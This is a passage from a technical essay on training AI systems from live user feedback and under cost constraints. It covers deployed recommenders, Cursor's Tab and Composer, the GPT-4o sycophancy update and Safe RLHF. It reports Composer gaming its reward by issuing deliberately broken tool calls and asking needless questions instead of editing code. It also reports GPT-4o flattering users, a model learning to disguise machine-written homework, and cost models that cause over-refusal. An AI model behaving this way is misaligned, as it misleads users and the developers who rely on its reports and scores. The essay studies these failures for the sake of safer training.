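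In the shop, one version of the program that classified customers' reactions mistook polite farewells for approval. On the first night, three of its five runs trained on one to three failed attempts that had been counted as successes, and their scores fell almost to zero. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified only 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks but then declined, for unknown reasons. They were training on only about two attempts a day, few of which were failures.

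On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, success depends on a database the customer never sees. 80% of the accepted lessons were failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the model. The program had understood the customers correctly, but they were mistaken about the result, so better reading of their reactions couldn't help. In one run, the model completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days. If customers had thanked it equally often after successes and failures, 83% of its lessons would have been failures. The 80% figure is close to that, so the thanks contained almost no information about whether the model had done the job.

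In the airline tasks, the reactions were misleading. Before any training, the program detected approval after 30% of failed tasks and only 6% of successful ones. One likely reason is that some of the successes were correct refusals of a request.

The larger of the two models completed 23% of its test tasks before training and 4% after 30 days of learning from users' thanks. Thanks for failed attempts may not explain the whole decline, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from attempts that had actually succeeded. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

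Across 97 of the shop runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons in the first two weeks correlated at −0.81 with its final score. That figure overstates the effect of bad lessons, because once a model has collapsed, it has only failures to learn from. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation is −0.61. The first night is a better test, because all runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a separate program to read reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less out of 100. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never learned from anything.

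### Zero violations on record

Let $C(\pi)$ be the true harm rate of a policy and $\tilde C(\pi)$ the recorded one. An algorithm that works from the records can guarantee at most that

$$\tilde C(\pi_k)\le d\quad\text{for every policy }\pi_k\text{ used during learning.}$$

The true rate is $C(\pi_k)=\tilde C(\pi_k)+\big(C(\pi_k)-\tilde C(\pi_k)\big)$, and the guarantee doesn't limit the part in brackets, which is the harm missing from the records.

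Suppose the news app measures harm by counting complaints, and a third of harmed readers complain. The health stories harm 13% of readers, but the recorded rate is 4.3%, which is below the 5% limit. The penalty weight therefore starts at zero and never rises, so the app shows health stories in every session. In a year, they harm readers in 676,000 sessions, while the limit allows 260,000. The positive-part sum, computed from complaints, is zero every week. OptPess-LP would also eventually treat the health stories as safe, and its proof would be correct for the recorded harm.

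The limit can even favour better-hidden harm. For example, two versions of the health stories might satisfy and harm equally many readers. If readers complain about half of the harms from the first version, its recorded rate is 6.5%. If the second version ends with a reassuring sentence, and readers therefore complain about only a quarter of its harms, its recorded rate is 3.3%. An app that keeps complaints below 5% can show the second version in every session, but not the first. Enforcing the limit then changes which stories readers see without reducing the number of readers harmed. The booking chatbot made a similar switch when the judge's filter removed its lies but not its attempts to discourage people.

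### Asking users later

If a harm becomes visible with time, the team can ask users about it later. Liang and colleagues tested this by showing the simulated customers what had happened after their purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the true value of the chatbot's advice then both rose during training. In an online study with human participants, the method also led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction than training on immediate ratings.

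In that method a language model simulates the outcomes, so nobody has to wait for them. A news app's team would have to survey its readers, perhaps a month later, and those who had been harmed might have deleted the app by then. If health stories harmed 13% of readers, and those readers were a third as likely to answer as the rest, the harm rate in the survey would be 4.7%, just within the limit. A larger survey with the same bias would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. To correct the bias, the team would have to contact some of the people who didn't respond.

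Some people never discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who took real-world action on false beliefs that Claude had supported still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. These users would probably rate the conversations highly in a later satisfaction survey. Asking them what they did, such as whether they stopped taking a medicine, would be more useful.

### Checking outcomes independently

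When a record of the outcome exists, a team can check it without asking the user. For example, the airline's system shows whether a flight was booked. In Kongsilp's shop, runs that learned from the true outcome rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. Learning from correct outcomes did not prevent every decline in the τ²-bench runs, but it did keep failures out of the lessons. Kongsilp suggests also using later behaviour, such as returns and cancellations, since a customer who is polite about a bad purchase may still send it back.

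No database records whether a chatbot has misled someone about their health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India that measure changes in beliefs and behaviour, including some decisions with real stakes, after a conversation about public policy, finance or health. The study separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which could reveal attempts that failed. Experiments like these don't depend on whether people liked the conversation, but they take time. If the chatbot were updated every night, the results would describe an earlier policy.

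Auditors can cover far more conversations by having a language model read them, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their classifiers made mistakes, and because the study examined each transcript alone, it usually couldn't show what the person did afterwards. An audit also has to cover conversations with the product's own users. In the therapy experiment, the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain people, which is probably why general benchmarks missed it.

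A team could use an audit to correct its recorded harm rate, but the correction may not hold for the next policy. Suppose auditors find that local reporting harms 3% of the news app's readers, while complaints record only 1%. The team concludes that complaints miss two percentage points of harm and lowers the limit on recorded harm from 5% to 3%. Suppose also that health stories harm 13% of readers, while complaints record only 4%. The app could then show health stories in two-thirds of sessions and local reporting in the rest, and still meet the stricter limit with a true harm rate of 9.7%. The team has to audit again whenever the policy changes much, and it should keep some of the audits out of training so that the policy can't adapt to what the auditors miss.

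### Measuring harm by group

If an independent audit reported only an average, it would not show that the therapy chatbot targets vulnerable users. Only about 20 conversations in a random sample of 1,000 would be with these users, so the auditors would have to report a separate figure for them.

Sharma and colleagues found the most risk in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and higher rates when users showed signs of vulnerability. But conversations with these risks got better-than-average ratings in every subject area, so breaking down the ratings by subject would not have revealed the problem. The team needs a measure of harm for each group that doesn't depend on how that group rates its conversations.

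A team also needs to compare the right groups of users. Comparing users by age and country would not have revealed a chatbot that treated people differently according to their favourite colour. In another approach, Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbot two almost identical messages from users with different character traits and compared the replies. A team could run this comparison on every update, varying many details in turn, but it would still miss differences that depend on a detail nobody thought to vary, or on something that emerges only later in the conversation.

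## What deployed systems have reported

Most public information about products that learn from their users comes from the companies that run them, and these companies mostly describe failures they have already fixed. Only one of the systems below, a video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou, had explicit constraints in its design. The others had targets, release tests or written guidelines, so strictly speaking they had no constraints to violate, but some still treated users in ways their developers did not intend.

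### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if a high reward followed it. The recommender picked candidates from millions of videos, and its reward came from signals such as clicks and watch time. Google could not simulate its users realistically, so it had to recommend a video to people to learn how they would react to it.

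The recommender learned in slow rounds, with the team collecting data every several hours and updating the model many times before releasing a new version. Some of the data came from other YouTube recommenders, many of them outside the team's control, so the team used importance weighting to correct for the difference between those recommenders' choices and the new policy's. The correction was approximate because a neural network had to estimate how likely the other recommenders had been to make each choice, and because the weights did not account for how a new policy changes which situations users end up in. A confidence bound computed from such weights would not have the guarantee that safe policy improvement offers.

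Chen and colleagues also rejected the common precaution of keeping each new policy close to the last one until fresh data arrive. They argue that the available videos and user behaviour change so fast that the policy has to change substantially too. The same argument could apply to a news app, where yesterday's ranking may be of little use today. But a team that gives up this precaution depends more on testing each version.

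YouTube's team capped its importance weights so that a few chance views of a rarely shown video could not dominate an update. In a table of live experiments, Rawat lists a trial that raised the cap from $e^3$ (about 20) to $e^5$ (about 148) and reduced viewing time by 0.52%. In another trial, using 5% of traffic for exploration raised viewing time by 0.07%.

The 0.52% was a loss of reward and does not measure harm. A conservative bandit with $\alpha=0.01$ would have allowed this loss, because viewing time stayed above 99% of its usual level.

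Some newer systems reduce users' exposure to policies that are still being trained. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains only on sessions recorded under an earlier policy, so users never receive recommendations from its intermediate versions.

### Floors on likes and shares at Kuaishou

Kuaishou runs a short-video app similar to TikTok. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), its researchers Cai, Xue and colleagues treat recommendation as a constrained Markov decision process in which the goal is to maximise watch time while keeping likes, shares and other responses above set minimums.

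They found a standard Lagrangian method hard to use because several floors require several penalty weights to be tuned, and each attempt requires a long training run. A single model that predicts the sum of all responses also learns mostly about the common ones. In a public dataset from a video app, users clicked on 38% of videos but gave a "hate" reaction to only 0.048%. According to estimates from this dataset, the Lagrangian method raised the rate of hate reactions by 28% compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommender. A product that combined a rare harm with clicks in a single score could have the same problem.

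Cai and colleagues therefore trained separate policies for the other responses, then trained the main policy to increase watch time, with a penalty for departing from those policies. This two-stage method cut the estimated rate of hate reactions by 19%. But staying close to a policy that earns many shares doesn't guarantee any particular number of shares, so the method doesn't strictly enforce the floors.

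In the live test, Kuaishou randomly split users into groups and gave each group a different method. The models learned for a couple of days, then the team froze them and measured the results within one day. The table shows the change from the app's existing ranking.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
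| Trained only on interactions | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues give no values for the floors in their account of the live test, so readers can't tell whether either method met them. If the floors had been the existing ranking's levels, the Lagrangian method would have broken two of them and the two-stage method one. Comments fell under the two-stage method by less than the 1% change that Kuaishou treats as significant, and Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to a natural trade-off with watch time.

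The table covers only the frozen models. Cai and colleagues also plotted the two-stage method's results day by day. Shares and comments improved quickly at first, and then watch time rose while interactions fell slightly. The plot is one of the few published views of a live recommender as it learns. The live test counted shares, downloads and comments but not hate reactions, so the plot doesn't cover harm. Kuaishou later launched the method across its platform.

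### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on whether programmers accept those suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

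$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25 ,$$

so Tab does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method needs data from the policy that it is updating, so after each update Cursor releases the new version and collects users' responses to it. The data must come from live users because the reward is based on a programmer's decision. Jain says the whole step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so if every request went to the newest version, each version would handle at least 25 to 33 million requests before being replaced.

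The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, which means Tab mainly stopped showing suggestions they would have rejected.

The 25% threshold works as a fixed penalty, with one accepted suggestion making up for three rejected ones. It describes how a fully trained model should behave but does not limit the versions released during training. Jain does not report acceptance rates for those versions. A bad version would have distracted programmers, usually with little harm.

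### Composer and its two evasions

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage than Tab because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar training loop. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

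In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted behaviours that Composer learned from this training.

Composer learned to issue broken tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. A *tool call* is an instruction to read a file, for example, or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so such examples never received a bad score. Suppose a solved task scored 1 and a failed task −1. On a task that Composer could solve 30% of the time, a real attempt would score −0.4 on average, while a broken tool call would carry no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and scoring them as failures.

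The other was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues say it would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

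Both behaviours arose because Composer could avoid a bad score by not attempting the work its users had asked for. Tab can also avoid a bad score by showing nothing, which earns zero, but its developers want it to stay silent when it would probably be wrong. Cursor trains Composer on data from the version in use or one very close to it, so users were probably already encountering both behaviours while training reinforced them.

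Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users complain when a model fails to do its job, so every attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report. That is plausible for a command that visibly fails, but less so for an edit that works today despite a security hole, which a programmer may accept and keep. Even when users do report a bug, it has already wasted their time.

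The tests before each release resemble the accept-or-keep rule in safe policy improvement, but Jackson and colleagues give no error rate for them. One release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. Under Thomas's correction to his own guarantee, each test would need an error rate of about 0.003% to keep the chance of accepting any bad version in a year below 5%. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, a loss of 0.1% of kept edits per release would add up to more than 3% within a week.

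### Learning from programmers with less exposure

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar unexpected behaviour in simulated training. Cursor trained the model in environments that imitate coding sessions, and the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The company monitors such behaviour and occasionally adds rewards to correct it. The remedy is the same as in live training, but these mistakes appeared before any user saw them.

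A simulator that used the same rule for discarding examples could probably have revealed the broken tool calls too, because a program can recognise an invalid call. The needless questions are harder to catch in simulation. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and only a person can judge whether a question was worth asking.

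Other developers have begun to copy the live approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a recipe modelled on Cursor's, in which the model updates immediately when a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. After training, an A/B test compares the new model with the old one, and the new model goes into full use only if its acceptance rate is higher. This protects other users from a bad final model, but by then the programmers whose responses trained it have used every untested version.

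*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that learns from what programmers end up writing. The system tracks the place where it offered a suggestion, waits until the programmer has moved on, and records the code that ends up there. A larger model trims this code to the part the programmer needed at the time, and the completion model learns to imitate it. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the programmer supplies the right answer, the model doesn't have to try out uncertain suggestions to discover which ones earn a reward. This method only works where users correct the system's mistakes themselves, which a reader of a misleading health story can't do.

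### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
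| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Some people therefore used the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. Neither of OpenAI's statements estimates how many users were harmed.

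OpenAI's April update is a borderline case of live-user learning. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, roughly one every two months, and trained and tested each before release, so users received a finished version. But the reward for the April update included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. If each update learns from reactions to earlier ones, the series as a whole learns from live users, though much more slowly than Composer does.

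OpenAI believes that the new signal from thumbs data, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. When goals are combined in a weighted sum, adding one can reduce the influence of the others even if nobody changes them. A separate limit on sycophancy would have stayed the same when the thumbs data was added, provided OpenAI could measure sycophancy.

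The company's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release tests did not measure it. The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so the A/B test could easily repeat the mistake made in training and count a reply that won approval through flattery as an improvement.

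Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision. It now treats personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and has said it will add tests for sycophancy. It also plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would still miss harms that users never discover.

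### Love reactions and continuous updates

Meta's experiment with Love reactions also exposed users only to finished models, and a single round of training took one to two days. Han and colleagues combined three goals, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and predicted Love reactions at up to 0.3. Safety therefore had no minimum and could be traded off against the other goals, although the researchers found that it tended to conflict with Love reactions. They controlled the conflict by trying different weights.

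The version that said goodbye too often also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version with no weight on Love reactions. Han and colleagues noticed the needless goodbyes by reading conversations. As a remedy, they suggest that future work reward predicted Love reactions only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which would turn a weighted goal into a constraint.

Han and colleagues also propose using the Love model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. Such a test can stop a release that users would like less, but on its own it would probably have approved the GPT-4o update. They recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

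Their figures also show how large an A/B test must be to detect changes in rare events. For the version with less weight on Love reactions, the 95% confidence interval around the 9.7% increase ran from 0.7% to 18.7%, even with a million prompts per version. If one reply in 1,000 harmed a user and an update raised this rate by 10%, a test of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the increase, even if every harm were recorded.

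OpenClaw-RL, a framework from Princeton University, leaves almost no time between model versions. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the model answers the next request while one component scores its previous answer and another updates its weights. If a user repeats a question, the system can treat this as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the user explains what the model should have done, the system turns the explanation into a hint and uses it to adjust the probability of individual words.

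The reported tests of this personalisation used simulated people. In one, a language model played a student who wanted help with homework but didn't want to be caught using AI. After eight updates, the trained model's score for meeting the student's wishes had risen from 0.17 to 0.76, because it had learned to write less like a machine. A teacher marking such homework might well object, but the model received only the student's feedback. The speed of these changes is also a concern for a product with real users, because when updates take effect during use, a team has no natural point at which to run a release test. It would have to hold updates back to create one.

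### Trials of health apps

Researchers who test learning algorithms in health apps work much more slowly. In these trials, an algorithm may decide whether to send a health message to someone's phone, based on data such as heart rate and reported stress. Gazi and colleagues cite five such trials from 2024 and 2025. The algorithm learns during a trial, and the researchers analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next trial. Some teams, including Trella and co-authors, also publish their rules for monitoring the algorithm, so outsiders can compare what a team did with what it had planned. The companies' accounts describe monitoring in general terms, without comparable rules.

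### Which formal methods companies report using

The companies mostly rely on A/B tests, fixed weights and fast repairs. Kuaishou comes closest to using the constrained methods. It formulated its problem as a constrained Markov decision process and tried a Lagrangian method on live users, but preferred a method that doesn't enforce the floors. YouTube used importance weighting to train its recommender, but not to certify, with a stated confidence, that a new version was no worse than the old one. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release but doesn't publish a floor or an error rate. None of these companies reports using a conservative bandit, OptPess-LP or a Seldonian algorithm on its users.

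Companies may still use such methods without reporting it, because they have no duty to publish what they do. They also have understandable reasons to avoid them. OptPess-LP needs few states and a safe policy with known slack, while YouTube has billions of users and a catalogue that changes constantly. A conservative bandit would be easier to apply to a few broad choices, such as how much traffic to give a new version, but companies can already limit that by hand. A more serious obstacle is that companies lack a trustworthy measure of harm.

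Even the developers that have published the most leave out important details. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints failed Cursor's tests, how many people encountered the broken tool calls, or how long either behaviour lasted. OpenAI doesn't say which signals changed its mind over the weekend, so other companies can't learn which ones to watch. None of the accounts breaks down harm by group.

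Some of these figures would be easy to produce. Kuaishou plotted its recommender's results for each day of learning, and Cursor plotted how often Composer edited code over time. If a company also stated a limit for such a measure, outsiders could add up the amounts by which each version exceeded it to get the positive-part sum for the learning period. Companies already have the data on needless questions and lost comments, but to report harm to health or judgement, they would first have to measure outcomes that their products don't record.

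## How cost-constrained language-model fine-tuning differs

Some developers fine-tune language models with a reward, a cost and a limit on that cost, much as the news app learns to choose articles. But during this training, the model usually answers prompts from a stored list, and two other models score its answers. A training run can therefore exceed the limit thousands of times without any user reading a harmful answer.

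### Safe RLHF, step by step

Ordinary RLHF asks annotators which of two replies they prefer. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed reply is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so the annotators have to decide for themselves how to trade one quality against the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected the two judgements separately and treated safety as a constraint. To their knowledge, nobody had combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning before. Each round has five steps:

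1. The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt on a stored list.
2. Annotators label each answer safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime.
3. The annotators rank the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.
4. The developers train a *reward model* on the helpfulness rankings, and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
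5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%).

The cost model $C$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, which should be above zero if the answer is harmful and below zero if it is safe. Its training minimises the average, over pairs of answers, of

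$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ is the other one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The remaining terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Without them, zero would have no meaning, because adding the same number to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged.

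Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that every answer had to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they used a limit on the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights, $R$ is the reward model's score and $d$ is the limit. The method is Lagrangian, with a penalty weight $\lambda$ on the cost. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the version it started from. The weight follows the rule

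$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar C_k-d\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent cost scores and $\alpha$ sets the speed. The first round started with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$. At those settings, an average cost 6 points over the limit raises the weight by about 6% in one update, and an average 1 point under the limit lowers it by about 1%. The weight can therefore oscillate like the news app's, although it never reaches zero.

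### Results of the three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both safe and harmful answers. Before the second and third rounds, they *red-teamed* the latest model, attacking it with prompts designed to make it misbehave, and used the successful prompts to extend the prompt list.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting penalty weight | Red-teaming beforehand | Cost model's accuracy in telling safe from harmful |
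|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 95.62% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | Yes | 84.54% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | Yes | 85.88% |

The limit of −3 adds a safety margin, much as the news app could aim for 4.5% harm instead of 5%. The cost model may have become less accurate after the first round because the new prompts produced answers that were harder to classify.

On the test prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. When human judges compared the two models' answers directly, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer its answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The test prompts were chosen to cover the 14 categories and included red-team attacks, so the harm rates don't measure how often ordinary users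 would receive a harmful answer.

The cost model alone was not accurate enough to establish the 2.45% figure. It misclassified about 14% of answers in its third-round test, several times the rate of harm that remained.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the answers.

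### One harmful answer during training

Suppose one prompt on the stored list is "Is it safe to stop taking my blood-pressure tablets after a month of feeling well?" During the reinforcement-learning step, the model writes two answers. The first is advice to stop, and the second is advice to ask a doctor before changing anything.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Combined score at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
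| Stop taking them | 3 | 6 | $(3-6)/2=-1.5$ |
| Ask your doctor first | 2 | −5 | $(2+5)/2=3.5$ |

Safe RLHF divides by $1+\lambda$, which is 2 here, to keep the scores on a similar scale as the penalty weight changes. The training program compares each score with a prediction of the current model's usual score. If the prediction is 1, the update makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. The cost of 6 also enters the moving average, which raises the penalty weight. The program does not use the first answer again, and no one has stopped taking their tablets because of it.

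Harmful answers were useful in training because the model learned to avoid them by writing them and receiving bad scores. Dai and colleagues even encouraged variety by sampling at a *temperature* of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more probable than the model's own estimates do. They sampled two answers per prompt and went through the prompts three or four times in each round. With 10,000 prompts and three passes, a model would write 60,000 answers. If a tenth of them were harmful, no user would have read those 6,000 answers, whereas a live product would have sent them to people who had asked for advice.

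### Comparison with live-user learning

| | Learning from live users | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets the output during training | Users | The reward and cost models, and annotators when they collect labels |
| What the cost measures | What happened to users, as far as anyone records it | How harmful the text looks to a model trained on annotators' judgements |
| Whether a bad sample can be discarded | No, because the score comes after a user has seen it | Yes, because the score comes before anyone has to read it |
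| How many answers the system can try per prompt | Usually one | As many as the developers can afford to compute |
| When the limit must hold | For every policy that serves users | For the finished model, before release |
| What is guaranteed | With some methods, every policy stays within the limit on recorded harm, given a known safe policy | Nothing formal, though later methods offer guarantees for the finished model |

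The first premise of the argument against training-time violations, that the system carries out its exploratory action on a person, is false for most of the answers in Safe RLHF. The run may still have a large positive-part sum of violations. Alpaca-7B, for example, starts far over the limit, and the early updates can only bring it down gradually. But these violations are in draft answers, and keeping every intermediate version of the model within the limit would slow training without protecting any user.

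A live product can gain some of the same protection by filtering. For example, a chatbot can write ten drafts and use a cost model to reject the worst before the user sees one. This protects users only from harms the cost model detects, and a draft it wrongly approves can still reach them. Filtering also prevents the system from learning how users would have reacted to the rejected drafts.

### How far to trust the cost model

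User feedback can reward a harmful answer, as when a user thanks a chatbot for encouraging a gambling habit. A cost model avoids this weakness because the user's thanks do not lower the cost it assigns to the answer. But it scores the text without information about what the reader did next. The same list of drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis.

A cost model can also misclassify text. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacted to alarming words. In one example, a writer asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rated the answer unsafe even though it recommends calling a locksmith.

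Pandit and colleagues also tested 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of them as safe. Their own cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. On these prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model therefore rejected most of the safe answers. A language model trained with such a cost model may refuse harmless requests, which can harm someone who urgently needs help.

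The older cost model looks much better in other results. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the released first-round version on a different set of prompts, and 90.58% of a Safe RLHF model's answers were rated safe. The two teams may also have used different score cut-offs to classify answers as safe. A safety percentage from a cost model therefore means little without the prompts, model version and cut-off used to produce it.

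Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors partly to training on comparisons. They argue that because five answers to a prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels, the rankings outweigh the labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. This explanation is weaker than their evidence that the errors occur. In Dai and colleagues' formula, every comparison also includes the labels of both answers, so ten pairs contribute twenty label terms.

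Their own cost model uses only labels. They trained it on 2,500 prompts and answers, and labelled an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended. This rule makes the labels more uniform, but it doesn't help the cost model distinguish the nurse from the person in crisis.

### What later methods limit

Later methods change what the limit applies to or how training enforces it. None of the methods below caps the number of harmful answers the model may write during training.

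Suppose a model gives a harmless answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful one with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero although half of its answers are harmful. Peng and colleagues call this *safety compensation*. The news app's average over readers has a similar problem, because many safe sessions offset repeated harm to a few people.

*Rectified policy optimisation* replaces the cost with $\max\{0,C(x,y)\}$, so a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one. It optimises safe answers for helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to harmful ones. The penalty weight can rise to a cap but never falls, which removes the cause of the news app's five-week cycle.

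Starting from Alpaca-7B, the method produced a model with 96.08% safe answers, compared with 90.58% for Safe RLHF. These figures come from the cost model that Peng and colleagues trained against, so GPT-4's judgments are a more independent check. On partly different prompts, GPT-4 judged 72.03% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF. The new model was safer by both measures, but it fell well short of the goal that every answer be safe.

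Peng and colleagues also plotted the number of unsafe answers in each training batch. The number fell during training, but the plot only records the violations that occurred, because the method sets no limit on how many a batch can contain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. During training, the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty must stay under the limit. The finished model is then tested on a separate set of prompts, and it passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit.

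Suppose the finished model's average cost is −0.5, its scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is zero. With 100 test answers, the 90% upper bound on the average cost is about 0.14, so the model fails. With 4,000, the bound is about −0.40 and the model passes.

In 30 trials with a permitted error rate of $\delta=0.1$, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 trials would succeed only about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence for the bound. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

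The guarantee also relies on the cost model's score to define harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the terms for safety labels. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies, so an average cost below zero need not mean that most answers, or any particular share of them, are safe. If a fine-tuned model fails the test, a developer may go back to the original model, which could be more harmful.

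**Fixing the penalty.** Pandit and colleagues replaced the changing weight with a fixed one and applied the penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[C]-d\}.$$

On the news app, with any fixed penalty weight above 1, the highest-scoring policy would be the best permitted mixture, which shows health stories in 20% of sessions. Each further health story would lose more through the penalty than it gained in satisfaction. For language models, Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight makes the excess cost at the optimum arbitrarily small.

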